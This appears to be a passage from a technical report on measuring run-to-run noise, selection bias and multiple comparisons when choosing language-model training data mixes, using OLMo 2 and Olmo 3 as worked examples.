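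To separate the sources of run noise, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 one-billion-parameter models on a single mix, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. They also measured how much scores changed within a run. On ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, a one-billion-parameter model's scores varied by up to 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints, so stopping the run slightly earlier or later could have changed the reported score by that much.

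Benchmarks with more noise among the last checkpoints also tended to have more of every other kind of noise. The R² was 0.82 with noise from starting values, 0.86 with noise from data order, and 0.95 with noise along the whole run, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. Measuring noise among late checkpoints takes no extra training, so Heineman and colleagues use it as a stand-in for the other kinds.

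A developer can use these correlations to identify noisy benchmarks, but not to conclude that a new seed moves a score by as many points as a new checkpoint does. A range of 1.7 points over 30 checkpoints implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Madaan and colleagues found 0.8 points between seeds on the same test, although in a different model.

Heineman and colleagues also give the closest available figure for OLMo 2. Over the last 30 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of the GSM8K score was 5.3% of the average. If the average was near the pretrained model's score of 24.1%, the standard deviation was about 1.3 percentage points, or 1.0 after allowing for disagreements between equally skilled models. The standard deviation was 15.3% of the average for the smallest OLMo 2 model and 2.4% for the largest.

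### Run noise in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, report the largest variation between runs in a fine-tuned model's overall score. They fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and tested it with greedy decoding on a fixed set of 1,000 questions in math, commonsense and logic. After weeks of trying to raise its score with better training data, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and they dropped five conclusions they had already written down.

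The usual margin of error from question sampling was 3.4 points, which corresponds to a standard error of 1.7, but the standard deviation between the three runs was 4.4. Much of this came from one run that failed to put its answer in the requested form on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect an occasional failure rather than steady random variation, in which case a normal distribution describes the noise poorly. A difference of 6.9 points between two recipes, which they estimated from 15 separately trained models, was the one effect that held up despite this variation.

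Other measurements are mostly smaller. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same math data. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) covers a much smaller model and several methods, including LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) covers reinforcement learning on programming problems, and *SD-Search* (2026) covers models that learn to use a search engine. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tests how well AI agents can improve other language models and includes repeats with different training seeds.

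| Source | Model and training | Runs | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* | 14 billion parameters, fine-tuning | 3 | 1.0 points on 500 math problems, 2.0 on a 30-question contest |
| *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* | 0.8 billion, LoRA | 3 | 0.9 to 1.6 points on four tests, including GSM8K |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 35 billion, LoRA | 3 | 4.4 points |
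| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion, reinforcement learning | 3 | 0.7 to 1.0 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion, reinforcement learning | 3 | 0.5 points or less |
| *SD-Search* | 3 billion, reinforcement learning | 5 | 0.8 points, averaged over several tests |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | 4 billion, recipes from AI agents | 3 | mostly 1 to 3 points, up to 5.6 on math and 6.9 on code |

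The standard deviation between runs is commonly about 1 point and can be several times that. Each estimate is rough. The 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about half the estimate to six times it, or from 2.3 to 27.7 points for Kirouane and Petrocheilos.

Repeated runs can also settle a comparison. Over five runs each, the new method in *SD-Search* averaged 42.8% and a rival trained by reinforcement learning averaged 40.4%, both with a standard deviation of 0.8. Counting each run as one observation, the gap is 4.7 standard errors. The new method's five runs show no advantage over a third method, which averaged 42.9%.

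A permutation test on the run scores needs at least four runs per mix to reach p < 0.05, just as a comparison needs six discordant questions, because with fewer even a completely one-sided result is not significant. Suppose that every run on one mix beats every run on the other. With three runs per mix, there are 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups of three, and two of them are as one-sided as this, so the p-value is 0.1. With four runs per mix, it is 2/70, or 0.03.

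### Training seeds and decoding seeds

Papers on language models also use the word "seed" for the random numbers used to generate a model's answers. Changing this decoding seed measures answer noise in one finished model. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) scored nine models 20 times each on contest problems, using different decoding seeds. Scores of the same model varied by up to 15 points on a contest with 30 questions and by up to 13 points on one with 40. They call these figures standard deviations, but they must be ranges, because answer noise on 30 questions cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points.

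Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated published models that had been trained with reinforcement learning from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill. The Open-RS project had claimed gains of 10 to 15 points for three of them. In the new evaluation, these three averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on the 30-question contest over ten decoding seeds, compared with 28.7% for the starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues found robust gains in only one of the models trained this way, DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0%.

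They compare some of these gains with the spread of single evaluations, which is too strict a test for averages of ten. Another model, STILL-3, scored 34.7%, a gain of 6.0 points, which they count as no improvement even though it is about 2.6 standard errors if answer noise is the only source of error. They may still be right, because 30 questions leave a lot of question noise and the gain shrank to 1.7 points on the next year's contest.

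From these results they conclude that the field lacks a reliable recipe for this kind of reinforcement learning. Ten decoding seeds per model cannot establish a claim about recipes, because each model came from one training run, and a second run with the same recipe might have turned out better or worse.

### The variance of a gap between two mixes

Suppose that a developer trains R models on each mix and that each model answers each of n questions K times. The variance of the gap between the two mixes' average scores is then approximately

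variance = 2σ²/R + ω²/n + 2a/(nRK).

The first term is run noise, doubled because both mixes contribute. The ω² in the second term measures how much the gap between the mixes varies from question to question. In the third term, a is the average answer variance of one model on one question, and RK is the number of answers each mix gives to each question. With one run per mix, the paired standard error from the earlier sections covers the second and third terms but not run noise. A fuller formula would add a term for models from the same mix being good at different questions. Omitting that term slightly overstates the benefit of repeated answers.

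For two models that score about 63.5%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their marks, the second and third terms add up to 0.232/n. The table attributes four-fifths of this sum to answer noise, as in Miller's example after the correction described earlier. Its values for σ are 1.0, the estimate for OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model, and 4.4, the value from Kirouane and Petrocheilos.

| Source of variance (one run per mix, one answer per question) | 200 questions | 1,319 questions |
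|---|---|---|
| Run noise, if σ = 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Run noise, if σ = 4.4 | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| Question noise | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Answer noise | 9.3 | 1.4 |

The variances are in squared points. If σ is 1.0, answer noise dominates on 200 questions, but run noise is the largest term on the full test of 1,319. If σ is 4.4, run noise is much larger than the other two terms combined on either test. Run noise equals the other two terms combined when σ is 2.4 points for 200 questions and 0.9 points for the full test.

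The largest result in OLMo 2 is a 35-point gain from adding math data. This exceeds the margin of error for a gap on 200 questions even in the pessimistic case, where σ is 4.4 and the margin is 13.9 points.

The difference on MMLU was smaller than the one on GSM\* but looked better established. Variation between runs makes it doubtful. Web FT7-FW2 beat PT Mix by 1.3 points on 14,042 questions, and these were the highest and lowest MMLU scores of the seven general mixes. If the seven had been equally good, and run noise and answer noise together had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, their scores would typically have spread over about 1.3 points. The filtered pages may well be better, but one run per mix isn't enough to show it.

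### Spending on questions, answers or runs

In Miller's example of 198 questions, ten answers per question instead of one cut the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The formula is

2.8 × √((ω² + 2a/K)/n),

with ω² = 1/9 and a = 1/6. The gain is large because answer noise accounts for three-quarters of the variance at K = 1 and ten answers remove nine-tenths of it.

Averaging ten answers doesn't reduce run noise, because all ten come from the same trained model. If that run turned out 3 points better than the mix usually does, the average is also 3 points too high. With σ at 1.0, Miller's figures become 13.8 and 8.5 points. With σ at 4.4, they become 21.9 and 19.0, so the 1,782 extra answers per model help very little.

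The next table gives the margin of error for a gap under several designs, on the same assumptions as before.

| Design | Margin if σ = 1.0 | Margin if σ = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 1 answer, 1 run per mix | 7.2 points | 13.9 points |
| 200 questions, 10 answers, 1 run | 4.5 points | 12.7 points |
| 200 questions, 1 answer, 2 runs | 5.5 points | 10.1 points |
| 1,319 questions, 1 answer, 1 run | 3.8 points | 12.5 points |
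| 1,319 questions, 4 answers, 1 run | 3.2 points | 12.3 points |
| 1,319 questions, 1 answer, 2 runs | 2.8 points | 8.9 points |
| 1,319 questions, 1 answer, 4 runs | 2.1 points | 6.3 points |

With σ near 1, a developer limited to 200 questions should sample ten answers to each question before doing a second training run. The repeated answers help more than a second run and take at most about a million output tokens, compared with 580 million training tokens for OLMo 2's shortest microanneal. This also keeps the held-back questions unseen. The answers have to be sampled because greedy decoding would return the same answer ten times.

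Once the developer has 1,319 questions, or many answers to each of 200, more testing achieves little and extra compute should go to training runs. Even with unlimited questions, detecting a true gap of 2 points with 80% power takes four runs per mix if σ is 1.0 and 76 if σ is 4.4. With σ at 1.0, a gap of 1 point takes 16. Kirouane and Petrocheilos made a similar calculation for 90% power and found that even their largest effect, 6.3 points, needed 11 runs per configuration, which was more than they could run.

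### When repeated runs cost too much

The main objection to repeating training runs is cost. A team that can barely pay for one large run will not pay for four, and Heineman and colleagues say that seed noise and data-order noise are too expensive to measure for large models. Their 20 small models, however, took only 23,000 processor-hours. At the $2 per hour that the Olmo 3 report assumes, that is $46,000, less than 2% of the cost the report gives for training one 32-billion-parameter model.

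So one partial remedy is to repeat small runs and use their estimate of σ for the large ones. The measurements suggest that this usually overestimates the noise in the large runs, because noise tends to fall with size. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* the 32-billion-parameter model varied less than the 7-billion one, and the relative checkpoint noise of the OLMo 2 models shows the same trend. The 35-billion-parameter model of Kirouane and Petrocheilos shows that size alone does not guarantee low noise.

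Microanneals are small enough to repeat. OLMo 2's runs with one and two copies of the math data used 0.58 and 0.80 billion tokens. Four runs of each would take 5.5 billion tokens, about a ninth of one full mid-training run. The margin on 1,319 questions would then be about 2.1 points if σ is 1.0, so the measured gap of 2.5 points would be just large enough to be significant.

Ettinger and colleagues also changed the method for Olmo 3 by comparing each microanneal with a baseline run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone, which separates the effect of a data source from the effect of further training. However, if every source is compared with the same baseline run, a baseline score that is a point too low by chance makes every source look a point better. They also periodically train on full candidate mixes of 100 billion tokens, so a source that helps in both kinds of run is supported by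 at least two runs.

Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints needs no extra training, and Heineman and colleagues found that it modestly improved predictions from small models to large ones on most benchmarks. It reduces the variation that comes from where training stopped and some of the noise in the model's answers. But the checkpoints all share the same starting weights and data order, so averaging doesn't remove the variation those cause. Wang's software-repair comparison, which averaged over five checkpoints, has the same limit, so it is strong evidence about those two runs but weaker evidence about the two ways of training.

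A developer can also average the models themselves into a "soup". Walsh and colleagues made the final 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by averaging the models from three mid-training runs on the chosen mix. According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), the 13-billion-parameter model is also a merger of several runs, while the 1-billion-parameter model is a single run that the team picked from several.

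Averaging parameters across runs makes the final model depend less on any one data order. But developers do this after choosing the mix, and the rejected mixes still had one run each. A developer also could not fairly compare an averaged model from one mix with a single run from another, since averaging can raise the score by itself.

The OLMo 2 team could have estimated run noise from its six experimental soups, each of which combined three runs, for 18 in total. Pooling the variation within these sets of three would estimate σ to within about −30% and +65%, assuming that run noise is similar across the sets. The team could then have added run noise to the margin of error of every other comparison.

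## Choosing the best of many mixes on the same questions

The margins so far suit a comparison that the developer chooses in advance, such as one copy of the math data against two. Walsh and colleagues chose among many more candidates. They may have used the same 200 questions to compare 50 models: seven general mixes, 19 microanneals, six soups and the 18 runs averaged to make the soups. The highest score on a long list is usually partly due to luck, so a developer who picks a mix for its high score will tend to overrate it, an error called selection bias.

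### Why the best score is too high

Suppose a developer trains eight mixes and all eight models have a true accuracy of 63.5%. Their scores on GSM\* will still differ by chance, and the developer will pick the model with the highest score. That model's luck would not carry over to 200 new questions, where its expected score would be 63.5%.

To find the size of the excess, write the score of mix j as

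sⱼ = p + S + eⱼ.

Here p is the true accuracy, S is the noise that all the mixes share, and eⱼ is the noise particular to mix j. If the sample happens to contain many easy questions, S is positive and every score rises. When each score has standard error SE and any two scores have correlation ρ, the variance of S is ρ × SE² and the variance of eⱼ is (1 − ρ) × SE².

S is the same in every score, so the highest score is p + S + (the largest eⱼ). This shared noise cannot change which mix wins, and it averages zero, so the winner's average excess comes only from the eⱼ. With a standard error of 3.4 points and a correlation of 0.5, each eⱼ has a standard deviation of 3.4 × √0.5 = 2.4 points.

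The largest of K independent draws from a standard bell curve is below x only if all K draws are, which has probability Φ(x)ᴷ. Averaging over that distribution gives a number m that depends only on K, and the expected excess is

m × SE × √(1 − ρ).

| Equally good mixes | m | Expected excess of the winner | Excess if run noise σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.0 points | 2.2 points |
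| 8 | 1.42 | 3.4 points | 3.7 points |
| 19 | 1.84 | 4.4 points | 4.8 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 5.4 points | 5.9 points |

Most of the excess comes from the first few candidates. Going from 8 mixes to 50 adds only 2 points.

The table assumes that the mixes are equally good. A mix that is far behind cannot win by luck, so the TinyGSM-Inline run, at 25.0%, does not increase the excess of a winner at 70.0%. The table also assumes a correlation of 0.5. If the models agree more, with a correlation of 0.75, the excess falls to 2.4 points for 8 mixes and 3.1 for 19.

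Real differences between the mixes also reduce the excess. Suppose the true accuracies of eight mixes vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the winner's score is then 4.5 points above the eight mixes' average, but its true accuracy is only 1.8 points above. The mix with the highest true accuracy is 2.8 points above average, so choosing by GSM\* loses about 1 point of true accuracy. With 19 mixes, the winner's score is 5.8 points above average and its true accuracy 2.4. The developer therefore gains by trying more mixes, and the mix with the highest score is still the best guess, but its score overestimates its true accuracy by more.

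Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this bias on public leaderboards. Their correction needs only a record of which model solved which task. They drew a smaller random set of tasks, found the model that led on that set, and measured how far its score there exceeded its score on all the tasks. They averaged this over 5,000 draws and scaled the average down to account for the full test's larger size. As a check, they split each benchmark in half, picked the leader on one half and rescored it on the other. The leader's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it.

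On the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 models tied for first at 79.2%, and the correction lowers both to 78.3%. This 0.9-point drop is small, but seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller. Scores at the bottom of a leaderboard tend to be too low, since bad luck helped to put those models there.

The bias from picking the best-scoring mix is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. Getting it below 1 point for 19 equally good mixes at 63.5% would take about 3,900 questions, roughly three times the size of the GSM8K test set.

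### False alarms and their corrections

A developer who tests many gaps for significance also risks false alarms. If two mixes are equally good, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. For 19 independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%.

Tests against one shared baseline are not independent, because a baseline that scores low by luck makes every mix look better. With this dependence, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 41%. Comparing every mix with every other raises that chance. Eight equally good mixes make 28 pairs, with a 51% chance that at least one gap looks significant. For 19 mixes and 171 pairs, the chance is 90%.

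The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 19 tests, a gap is significant only if p < 0.0026, which requires a gap of about 3.0 standard errors instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, however the tests depend on one another.

The correction reduces power. On 200 questions, at the usual correlation of 0.5, a single test detects a true 10-point gap 84% of the time, while the corrected test detects it only 47% of the time. The minimum detectable difference rises from 9.5 to 13.1 points, and bringing it back to 9.5 takes nearly twice as many questions. Under the exact test, the smallest gap that can be significant rises from six questions to ten.

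Other corrections are less strict than Bonferroni. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/19, the next smallest with 0.05/18, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant gaps. Dunnett's test is for comparisons with one baseline and lowers the threshold slightly, from 3.0 standard errors to about 2.9. The Benjamini–Hochberg method gives a weaker guarantee, that on average no more than 5% of the gaps it declares significant are false alarms. It suits a developer who is screening data sources for a later test and can tolerate a few that don't help.

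All of these corrections require the number of tests. Walsh and colleagues state that they ran 19 microanneals, so a reader can apply Bonferroni to any gap they published. The nine-question gain from doubling the rewritten TinyGSM problems could have been significant as a single comparison but cannot be after the correction. The 35-point gain from adding math data is about 7.5 unpaired standard errors and easily remains significant.

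Readers cannot calculate the selection bias because the team published results for only seven of the 19 runs. Those seven used about 27 billion of the 130 billion tokens, so roughly four-fifths of the computation went into runs with no published score. The best published score, 70.0%, may not be the highest of all 19. The other 12 runs add little to the bias if they tested poor data and scored far lower, but a good deal if several scored close to 70%.

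Choosing among benchmarks after seeing the scores adds hidden comparisons. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a comparison of several ways to keep a model's training stable. One method had the best held-out accuracy at step 40, while another had the highest training reward over 100 steps, about 67% above one of its rivals. Verma advises developers to choose the measure and the training budget before comparing methods. OLMo 2's general mixes raise the same issue, since + Math scored highest on GSM\* and + Math + Ins scored highest on free-form answers.

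### Reusing the same 200 questions

The calculations above assume that the developer chooses all the mixes before seeing any scores. In practice, developers use each round of scores to choose the next mixes, which statisticians call adaptive reuse of the questions. The OLMo 2 team saw that math data raised the GSM\* score, looked for better math data, and then tested how much of it to repeat. When a change raises the score on these 200 questions, part of the gain comes from the change happening to suit them, and that part carries over to every later mix that keeps the change.

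Walsh and colleagues also write that they derived their synthetic math data through "an iterative procedure aimed at fixing common errors in our math validation sets". If GSM\* was one of those sets, the team was fitting its data to the model's mistakes on its questions as well as using the scores. That may be harmless, because practice that corrects arithmetic errors should help on any word problem. But data that teaches the model to handle a phrase found in three of the 200 questions would raise the GSM\* score and do little elsewhere.

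For mixes listed in advance, the winner's excess grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of their number. When the choice of new mixes depends on earlier scores on the same questions, the excess can grow with the square root of the number itself. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed in 2015 how a contestant in a machine-learning contest could exploit this by submitting random answers many times, keeping the submissions that score above average, and combining them by majority vote. The contestant's leaderboard score rises even though they have learned nothing about the task.

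A developer choosing among training mixes has much less room than this, because they cannot take a vote among mixes question by question and each run costs too much to repeat thousands of times. Choosing among nineteen microanneals is therefore unlikely to come near the worst case, but the published scores are not enough to calculate the actual excess.

Theorists have designed ways to limit the damage. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, showed that adding carefully chosen noise to each answer lets an analyst put far more adaptive questions to a dataset than plain averages allow. The same group applied the idea to test sets in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their reusable holdout works like this:

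1. The analyst studies one dataset freely and can reach a second dataset, the holdout, only through an algorithm.
2. For each hypothesis, the algorithm compares the result on the two datasets.
3. If the results roughly agree, it returns the result from the first dataset, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout.
4. If they disagree, it returns the holdout result with some noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget.

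According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of disagreements this method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. For 200 questions the square is 40,000, but that figure doesn't account for the accuracy of the answers. The algorithm has to make its answers less precise, and a score on 200 questions is already uncertain by several points. A developer would also need a trustworthy first dataset. GSM8K's training problems would not work for OLMo 2, because the model was trained on them and its scores would be too high.

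Blum and Hardt proposed a simpler rule, the Ladder, for contest leaderboards. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set amount, so entrants learn nothing from small lucky gains. The guaranteed error is proportional to (log(Kn)/n)^(1/3) for K submissions and n questions. For 19 mixes and 200 questions this is about 0.35, or 35 points, before a constant factor, so the guarantee is useless at this size. The rule could still help in practice. For example, a team could agree to ignore any GSM\* gain below five points, though it would miss some small real gains.

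The best-known evidence on reusing test sets is more reassuring. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images. The classifiers' ranking stayed largely the same, and Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images instead of overfitting.

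The image-classification tests were far larger than GSM\*. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and ImageNet's evaluation set has 50,000. On 10,000 questions, the best of 19 equally good mixes would score about 0.6 points above its true accuracy by chance, compared with 4.4 points on 200 questions. The classifiers also differed from one another by much more than most of OLMo 2's microanneals did. The result makes it plausible that developers overfit a test more slowly than the worst-case theory allows, but it does not show that 200 questions can rank mixes that are two points apart.

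### The 1,119 questions that OLMo 2 held back

The OLMo 2 team looked at only 200 test questions (GSM\*) while choosing a mix, so luck on those questions cannot have inflated the model's score on the other 1,119. The final GSM8K score could still be inflated if it covers all 1,319 questions, the number listed in the appendix to the OLMo 2 report. The 200 questions would then make up 15% of the final test, so an excess of 4.4 points on them would raise the final score by about 0.7 points, well within its margin of error of 2.5. Publishing the score on the 1,119 questions alone would remove the doubt.

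The published scores allow a rough check for selection bias. Soup F, one of the six soups, and the final 7-billion-parameter model both scored 63.7% on MMLU. Both are averages of three runs of 50 billion tokens, so they are probably the same model. Soup F scored 74.5% on GSM\*, and the final model scored 67.5% on GSM8K, 7.0 points lower.

Selection cannot explain all of this. The pretrained checkpoint already scored 4.4 points higher on GSM\* than on GSM8K, before the team had chosen any mix, so the 200 questions are probably somewhat easier than the rest. This difference in difficulty is the shared noise S, which cancels when mixes are compared with each other but not when a GSM\* score is used as a forecast. The other 2.6 points are in the direction selection would produce, but they are less than one standard error.

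The team could have used a larger development subset and kept the full test unseen. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems of the same kind, which supplied only 2.7 million of the 10.7 billion math tokens in OLMo 2's mid-training data. Setting 1,000 of them aside would have cut the standard error of a score from 3.4 points to 1.5 and the expected excess for 19 equally good mixes from 4.4 to 2.0. The team would also have had to remove every rewritten copy of those 1,000 problems from the training data, including copies with changed numbers.

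A second option is to test the finalists once on a fresh confirmation set. The team could have set aside 400 of the held-back questions for this, but the margin of error of the final score would have risen from 2.7 points on 1,119 questions to 3.4 on the remaining 719. New questions would avoid this increase, but someone would have to write and check them.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues replaced subsets of 1,000 questions with full evaluation sets where available. They also held out four whole benchmarks, including a harder version of MMLU, to avoid overfitting to the benchmarks that guided development.

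### From 36 questions to 500

Verma, a practitioner, describes choosing a model on a subset even smaller than GSM\*. Verma used reinforcement learning to train versions v1 to v5 of a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search tool. At first Verma picked checkpoints by their scores on about 36 questions from each dataset, and later rescored them on 500.

| Dataset (v5, step 750) | About 36 questions | 500 questions | Fall |
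|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66.7% | 55.6% | 11.1 points |
| Natural Questions | 41.7% | 35.0% | 6.7 points |

Some neighbouring checkpoints swapped places on the larger test, but v5 remained the best version.

Selection would produce falls of this size. If checkpoints' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best of eight equally good checkpoints would score about 8 points too high on 36 questions. However, neither fall is surprising without selection, because the standard error of a score on 36 questions is also about 8 points. The evidence for selection is that both scores fell and that Verma had picked them as peaks.

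A change in the test procedure may also have contributed. Verma evaluated v5 twice on 500 questions per dataset, and the overall averages were 30.8% and 23.1%. With that many questions, noise from the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the 7.7-point difference. Verma lists possible causes, such as the data split, the description of the search tool and the script that extracts answers, but does not resolve the discrepancy. v5 was the best version in both evaluations.

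v5's top rank survived, but whether a top rank survives in general depends on how far ahead the leader is. In a much larger experiment, described in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared ten algorithms that learn to control robots and simulated bodies from recorded data. They ranked the algorithms on 57 datasets and then on thousands of random subsets of those datasets. Subsets of 10 datasets gave a different winner from the full collection 25% of the time, and subsets of 20 did so 15% of the time. Datasets vary more than word problems do, so these percentages do not carry over to GSM\*. By searching through the subsets, they also found some that ranked each of three different algorithms first, so a researcher free to choose the test could have made any of the three the winner.

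### Confirming and reporting a winner

For a model that samples its answers, the remedy that takes the least work is to run the winner on the same 200 questions again and use the new score. This removes the excess due to luck in its answers, but not that due to the choice of questions or the training run. If four-fifths of the noise in a gap is answer noise, as assumed earlier, the expected excess for 19 mixes falls from 4.4 points to about 0.9.

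Scoring on fresh questions removes both kinds of luck. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recommend this for developers who search over many prompts, a problem with the same structure. The developer fixes a shortlist, then scores it on a separate pool of questions. Their method repeatedly splits that pool, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the weighted choice. In tests on MMLU-Pro with eleven open models, scores reported this way sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default.

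In the main experiments, candidates that score 70% and 60% get weights of about 52% and 48%, so the result is close to the average of the shortlist. A developer who will use only the top mix needs weights that favour the leader much more strongly.

Six of the seven published OLMo 2 microanneals scored between 61.0% and 70.0%, with an average of 65.2%. The run with two copies of the rewritten TinyGSM problems scored highest.

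The first step is to shrink the winner's score towards the average. The variance of the six scores is 8.9 squared points. At a correlation of 0.5, noise particular to each mix accounts for about 5.7 of this, which leaves 3.2 for real differences. The best estimate keeps 3.2/8.9, or 36%, of the winner's lead over the average, which lowers its score from 70.0% to 66.9%. Six scores give only a rough estimate of the real variance. The calculation also does not use what the developer knows about the runs. The winner had far more training tokens than the others, which is a reason to shrink its score less. The seventh run, which scored 25.0%, is left out because it clearly does not belong to the same group.

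In the second step, the developer confirms the result by retraining the three highest-scoring runs with a new data order and scoring them on 1,000 problems set aside from the training split. Repeating the three runs takes about 20 billion tokens, less than half of one full mid-training run. If the developer chooses to compare the leader with one other run before seeing the new scores, the single test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The minimum detectable difference is then about 5.8 points if run noise is 1.0, compared with 14.2 for 19 corrected tests on GSM\*. If the developer picks the best of the three on the new questions, its score is again slightly too high, by about 0.9 points before run noise, so the published figure should come from the untouched test.

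The third step is to report the 19 runs and their scores, the winner's 70.0% on GSM\*, and its score on the new questions. Readers can then shrink the winner's score themselves. Verma went further and rechecked whether old claims rested on enough training runs. One claim, that a compressed form of training lost no quality, was based on a single run, and Verma openly retracted it.

When the candidates differ only in their proportions, the developer can use all the runs to predict the best mix instead of picking the run with the highest score. For Olmo 3's pretraining data, Ettinger and colleagues trained many small models, about five for every data domain, each on a different random mix. For each task they fitted a formula that predicts a model's result from the proportions in its mix, then searched for the mix with the best predicted average. Every run contributes to the formula, so one lucky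 run has little influence on the choice. The method works only if results change smoothly with the proportions. The chosen mix's predicted average can still be somewhat too high, so that mix also needs a confirming run.

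## Whether the ranking holds for larger models and other questions

If luck has put the wrong mix first, a developer can correct the ranking with more questions or a second training run. These steps don't help if the winning mix really is better for the model and questions in the experiment, but worse for the larger model the developer plans to build or the questions its users will ask.

### Random and systematic error

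Random error changes from one repetition to the next, so it averages out. Systematic error pushes the result the same way every time. Suppose a developer compares two mixes by training small models and scoring them on a development subset, but wants to know the gap between the mixes for a large model on math problems in general. Then

measured gap = wanted gap + b + e.

Here e is the random error, made up of question noise, answer noise and run noise. It shrinks as the developer adds questions, answers and runs. The systematic error, b, is the difference between the gap this procedure would show on average and the gap the developer wants to know. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't change it.

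Suppose mix A is truly 2 points better than mix B in the small model but 1 point worse in the large one, so b is 3 points. With 200 questions, where the standard error of a gap is about 3.4 points, a developer using the small model's scores wrongly picks A 72% of the time. This rises to 93% with 1,319 questions and 100% with unlimited questions.

### Decision accuracy

Most methods for choosing mixes on small models assume that mixes rank in largely the same order in small and large models, a property Chen and colleagues call rank invariance. Testing this assumption takes a lot of compute, because it requires training the large model on the mixes that ranked lower too.

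Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, ran this test with large models of 1 billion parameters. They collected 25 pretraining corpora, including web data filtered with the same kinds of quality filter as OLMo 2's general mixes. On each corpus they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million parameters up, with three seeds each, for a total of 1,050 models. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter. At every size except the largest, they stopped the second and third runs a quarter of the way through training to save computation.

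The measure is decision accuracy, the share of pairs of mixes that the small and large models rank the same way. If the small models rank three mixes A, B, C and the large ones rank them A, C, B, they agree on two of the three pairs, so decision accuracy is 67%. Guessing would give 50%. The 25 corpora make 300 pairs.

Models with 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of the pairs correctly, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They take about 2% of the computation of a 1-billion-parameter model. Very small models could predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, no model smaller than 1 billion parameters did much better than guessing. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to the scores of several small sizes and extending it to the large one, but none gave better decisions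 for the same computation.

A decision accuracy of 80% means that one pair in five is in the wrong order. Many of these mistakes matter little because the two corpora are nearly equal. But a developer needs to find the best mix, and even a high decision accuracy doesn't guarantee that. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, points out that a small model could rank 24 of the 25 corpora perfectly and put the worst one first. It would misorder only 24 of the 300 pairs, a decision accuracy of 92%, but the developer would choose a corpus 7.6 points below the best. In the actual data, the top-ranked corpus was within one point of the true best at only 4 of the 13 smaller model sizes.

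Other studies have found anything from near-perfect agreement to reversal. Zhang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Domain2Vec*, blended two data sources in six proportions and trained models of 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters on each blend. On the same validation text, the blends ranked almost identically at both sizes, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But the ranking changed a great deal from one validation text to another. *Olmix* (2026) reports correlations above 0.89 between 1-billion-parameter models and models with as few as 15 million. Both studies' correlations are based on how well the models predict text, not how well they solve problems.

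Agreement between small and larger models also depends on how the developer trains the small ones. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), the correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at much lower ones. According to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), very small models tend to be inaccurate guides for math and code because they have not trained enough to do either.

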